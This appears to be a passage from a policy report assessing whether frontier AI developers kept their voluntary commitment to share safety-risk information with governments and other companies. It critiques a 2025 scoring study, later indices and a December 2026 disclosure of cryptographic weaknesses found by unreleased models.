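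Thierer's description may be exaggerated, but a developer's consent means less when the government has shown that it can act without that consent. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. CSIS reports that the directive also blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos. Developers deciding whether to submit their next models would surely remember this. Some may cooperate more, and others may become more careful about what they reveal.

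Some of the companies now say voluntary arrangements are not enough. In a June 2026 policy proposal, OpenAI wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments" and called for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. Khan (2026), who annotated the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, pointed out that CAISI would have no power to block a release and a company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

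On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits, board oversight and regular meetings about safety standards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mascellino reports no commitment to share risk information with the government. Trump called the accord morally binding.

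### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

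The public learned of the problem in stages. On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies supported the call, including Google, Microsoft and the two that had made the discoveries. The same day, the NSA and two other government cyber offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part on Saturday.

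| What the two companies made public | What they withheld |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed | Which algorithms have them |
| They do not affect the US post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public | The methods used to find them |
| Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | Exactly when they made the discoveries |

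The statement does not specify how much technical detail the government received or whether the two companies shared their findings with each other, and it cites no legal duty to report. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the companies' responsible conduct to the September accord, but this kind of disclosure fits the 2023 promise much better. The flaws are in cryptography, not in an AI system, but an unreleased model that can find them clearly has a dangerous capability, and dangerous capabilities are among the subjects of the fuller White House document.

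The government also used the disclosure to warn others, which makes it stronger evidence than a membership or a signed agreement. Two of the seven companies gave officials specific, unwelcome information before the public knew of it, apparently by choice.

Withholding the methods was reasonable, since anyone who had them could start attacking systems that will take years to replace. But secrecy also kept independent cryptographers from assessing the findings. When Anthropic announced a different, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards on Monday of the same week, they were able to say that it was not practical. Caputo and colleagues report that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. And because the companies have not disclosed when they made the discoveries, outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

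### Duties that are now law

Some reporting in California and the EU no longer depends on companies' promises. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025 and now in force, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, with redactions if necessary, and to report serious safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, also includes incident reporting. According to CSIS, both set deadlines based on the severity of the incident. Both also protect whistleblowers, one of the main concerns in the 2024 staff letter.

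Incident reports cover only part of what the companies promised, because a developer can discover a jailbreak or a dangerous capability before anything goes wrong. The duties under California law may also not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and OpenAI's proposal would replace them with a federal law. Khan warned that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working test methods, the existing duties would end before the new ones could work.

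## A 2025 study that scored the same promise

A year after Heikkilä's review, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if public documents available by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%.

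The authors collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies. They then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it found. Two of them scored everything independently, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team resolved the rest through discussion. The authors call that rate substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded about half the points at random would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which left room for different views of what a company had promised.

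### The four indicators for Commitment 2

Heikkilä had worked from the fact sheet, while Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators from the fuller White House document. Four of those indicators cover information sharing.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Which of the original seven earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with companies | Sharing non-public information about safety risks, capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards, with safety as the main aim | All except Inflection |
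| Sharing with government | Sharing the same kinds of non-public information through a lasting arrangement, on the company's own initiative | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Belonging to a forum | Founding or joining a body dedicated to standards and best practices for frontier AI safety | All seven |
| Belonging to a forum that shares risk information | Membership of a body that passes on sensitive information and restricts both who can join and what members do with it | All except Inflection |

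These rules are stricter than the fuller document's loose wording because they require actual sharing from both the companies and the forum. That seems sensible, since almost any company could say it was working towards something.

Both versions of the promise mention civil society and academia, but none of the four scoring indicators does. A company could therefore score 100% on Commitment 2 without sharing any information with a university or campaign group.

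This omission affects how to judge Meta's case. Meta said it had kept the information-sharing promise by publishing material about what its models can and cannot do. The authors counted only sharing beyond public disclosure, so they rejected this claim and credited the material under the separate commitment on public reporting. Their rule makes sense for sharing with rivals and governments, since a company would hardly publish a working jailbreak to warn a competitor. But publishing is the obvious way to inform academics and civil society, so Meta had a better argument under the fact sheet than under the text the authors used.

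### The scores

Anthropic and OpenAI scored 100% on Commitment 2. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft scored 75%, and Inflection scored 25%.

Only the government indicator separates the top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, from the next four, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI earned it through their August 2024 agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models. Google had mentioned conferences and other meetings but had not made clear whether it shared non-public information there. Meta and Microsoft sold services to the federal government, but those sales did not show that they had told officials about risks. The study found no relevant evidence for Amazon. It also did not count the AI Safety Institute Consortium as a government channel, because it found no sign that companies passed non-public information through the consortium.

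Inflection missed the same point and two more that the other six earned as members of the Frontier Model Forum. Its only point was for joining the Consortium, which every signatory had done.

The 16 companies averaged 53% on Commitment 2, the same as the overall average. The original seven signatories averaged 75%, and the nine later ones averaged 36%.

Some of the later signatories' points are hard to reconcile with the scoring rules. IBM and Salesforce earned the company-sharing point for belonging to the AI Alliance, although the paper cites no private exchange there. But Inflection received no point for its involvement with the Partnership on AI, because it did not appear to include private sharing. Stability AI earned the point for a forum that shares risk information on the basis of its commitments about child sexual abuse material. Scale AI has the company-sharing point in the paper's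 summary of scores but not in the detailed justifications, and without that point the average would be 52%. These problems do not affect the results for the original seven signatories.

### How much depends on Forum membership

The paper's justifications for the six Forum members are very short. For sharing with companies, the reason in all six cases is that the company belongs to the Forum, which "facilitates information-sharing among companies". For the last indicator, the reason is that the Forum shares the relevant kind of information. The paper cites no particular warning, jailbreak or briefing to support either reason.

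Each member therefore earned two points for the same fact. The evidence for both points was also weak at the time, because the members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off date. The only limits the Forum has described on the use of shared information came with that agreement, and the study's test for its last indicator included such limits.

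The original seven companies earned 21 of a possible 28 points. Six of them are Forum members, and each has two points that depend on that membership. Removing those 12 points leaves 9 of 28, or 32%. Seven of the nine are for joining the Consortium and two are for the agreements with the US institute. The 32% is this report's calculation from the published scores, not the study's own figure. It is a lower bound because the Forum had helped with some informal briefings before the formal agreement, and members may have shared more that nobody has described.

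The same change moves Commitment 2, on information sharing, from near the top of the eight commitments to the bottom. As scored, it is the third-best result for the original seven companies, behind labelling AI-made content (100%) and narrowly behind public reporting. With the change, it would score 32%, the lowest of the eight, below the protection of model weights (38%).

The rule for the first indicator requires a company to have shared something, and membership alone does not show that. The study's approach still has some merit, because the fuller document presents a forum as a means of sharing, and companies that founded or joined a restricted body for that purpose had done more than those that stayed out. The seven Consortium points are different, because their indicator requires only that a company joined a body that works on standards.

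Forum members also score higher overall, averaging 74% across the study's 30 indicators against 41% for the other ten companies. Counting membership twice explains little of that gap, since the six would still average 68% without those two points.

### Comparison with the magazine's review

Heikkilä relied mainly on private replies from six companies, while Wang and colleagues used public documents. They could therefore score Inflection, which had not replied to Heikkilä. They also published a reason for every score, so readers who disagree with one can recalculate the result, which the magazine's grades do not allow. However, Heikkilä's method let companies mention things they had never published.

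Heikkilä gave information sharing her lowest grade, while the study gave the same seven companies three-quarters of the points. The ratings differ mostly because the study gave points for Forum membership, which did not satisfy Heikkilä. The authors say that their findings largely agree with hers, and they do agree on the underlying facts. Both reviews found companies in the Forum and the Consortium but little evidence of what they had shared there. The study's main new evidence was the pair of agreements with the US institute, which came after her article.

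The two reviews are not fully independent, because Bommasani contributed to both and the study thanks Heikkilä for discussions. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected teams would be. The study's rules also do not test whether a forum is independent of the companies that fund it, although Bommasani had raised that doubt in the magazine.

### The case for public evidence

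Wang and colleagues think it fair to judge the companies on public evidence, even for commitments that did not require them to publish anything, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. The method also treats companies alike, since each controls its own score by deciding what to disclose. The researchers argue that companies could probably reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

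The last argument is convincing for information sharing, since a company can report that it sent a warning without describing the flaw. But the method has a serious drawback here, because it gives no credit for sharing that stays secret. A company would earn two points for joining the Forum even if it never sent a warning, but nothing for secretly sending a rival ten working jailbreaks.

The compulsory reports under President Biden's 2023 order show that officials can receive detailed risk information that a search of company documents doesn't find. None of the justifications for the seven companies' scores mentions these reports, though the reports might have failed the study's test anyway because the law required them.

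The authors draw three recommendations from the whole exercise:

- A commitment should specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- It should fit the company or its place in the supply chain. The 16 signatories made essentially the same promises, although the authors do not consider Palantir, for example, a developer of frontier models.
- The public should be able to check it, for instance through a report six months later on what each company did.

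The third would have helped most with Commitment 2, and it need not expose any secrets. The authors praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and its actions on each, but add that such a page does not prove Anthropic has met them.

### Later assessments

The closest later assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, four of them original signatories, and sent them a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and not all of them graded every area. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and Meta received a D+. The index did not cover Amazon, Microsoft or Inflection.

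These grades are a poor measure of how well companies kept Commitment 2, because "information sharing" in the index mostly means openness to the public. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, what position it takes on AI regulation and whether it answered the institute's survey. Only one concerns reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies, and the panel did not grade it separately.

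The evidence under that indicator is more useful than the grade. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Anthropic had a written procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, drawn up to comply with California and EU law. A company can warn officials of a danger without a written rule, as OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses it disclosed in December, but the decision then depends on whoever is in charge at the time. The institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses one of its risk thresholds.

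The Future of Life Institute's only evidence of sharing between companies was the Forum's own announcements, and it noted that these did not specify who had shared what. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The 2025 study has much the same weakness.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the companies' voluntary safety system has begun to erode. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. This shows how easily a company can revise a promise that nobody enforces, but it isn't evidence that the companies share less about risks.

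Public disclosure seems to have declined as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how open they are about their data, their models and the effects of their products. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although part of the fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. The five Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both this index and the White House study. The index does not measure private sharing, but if companies publish less, a repeat of the White House study could score them lower even if they shared just as much in private.

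Neither index scored Commitment 2 again. Under the 2025 study's rules, Google and Microsoft would now probably earn the government point for the testing agreements they signed in May 2026. That would raise the original seven companies' total from 21 to 23 of 28 points (82%). The 12 points for Forum membership would also be better supported because the Forum now has a signed agreement and reports that members use it. However, a scorer still could not tell which of the six companies had earned their points.
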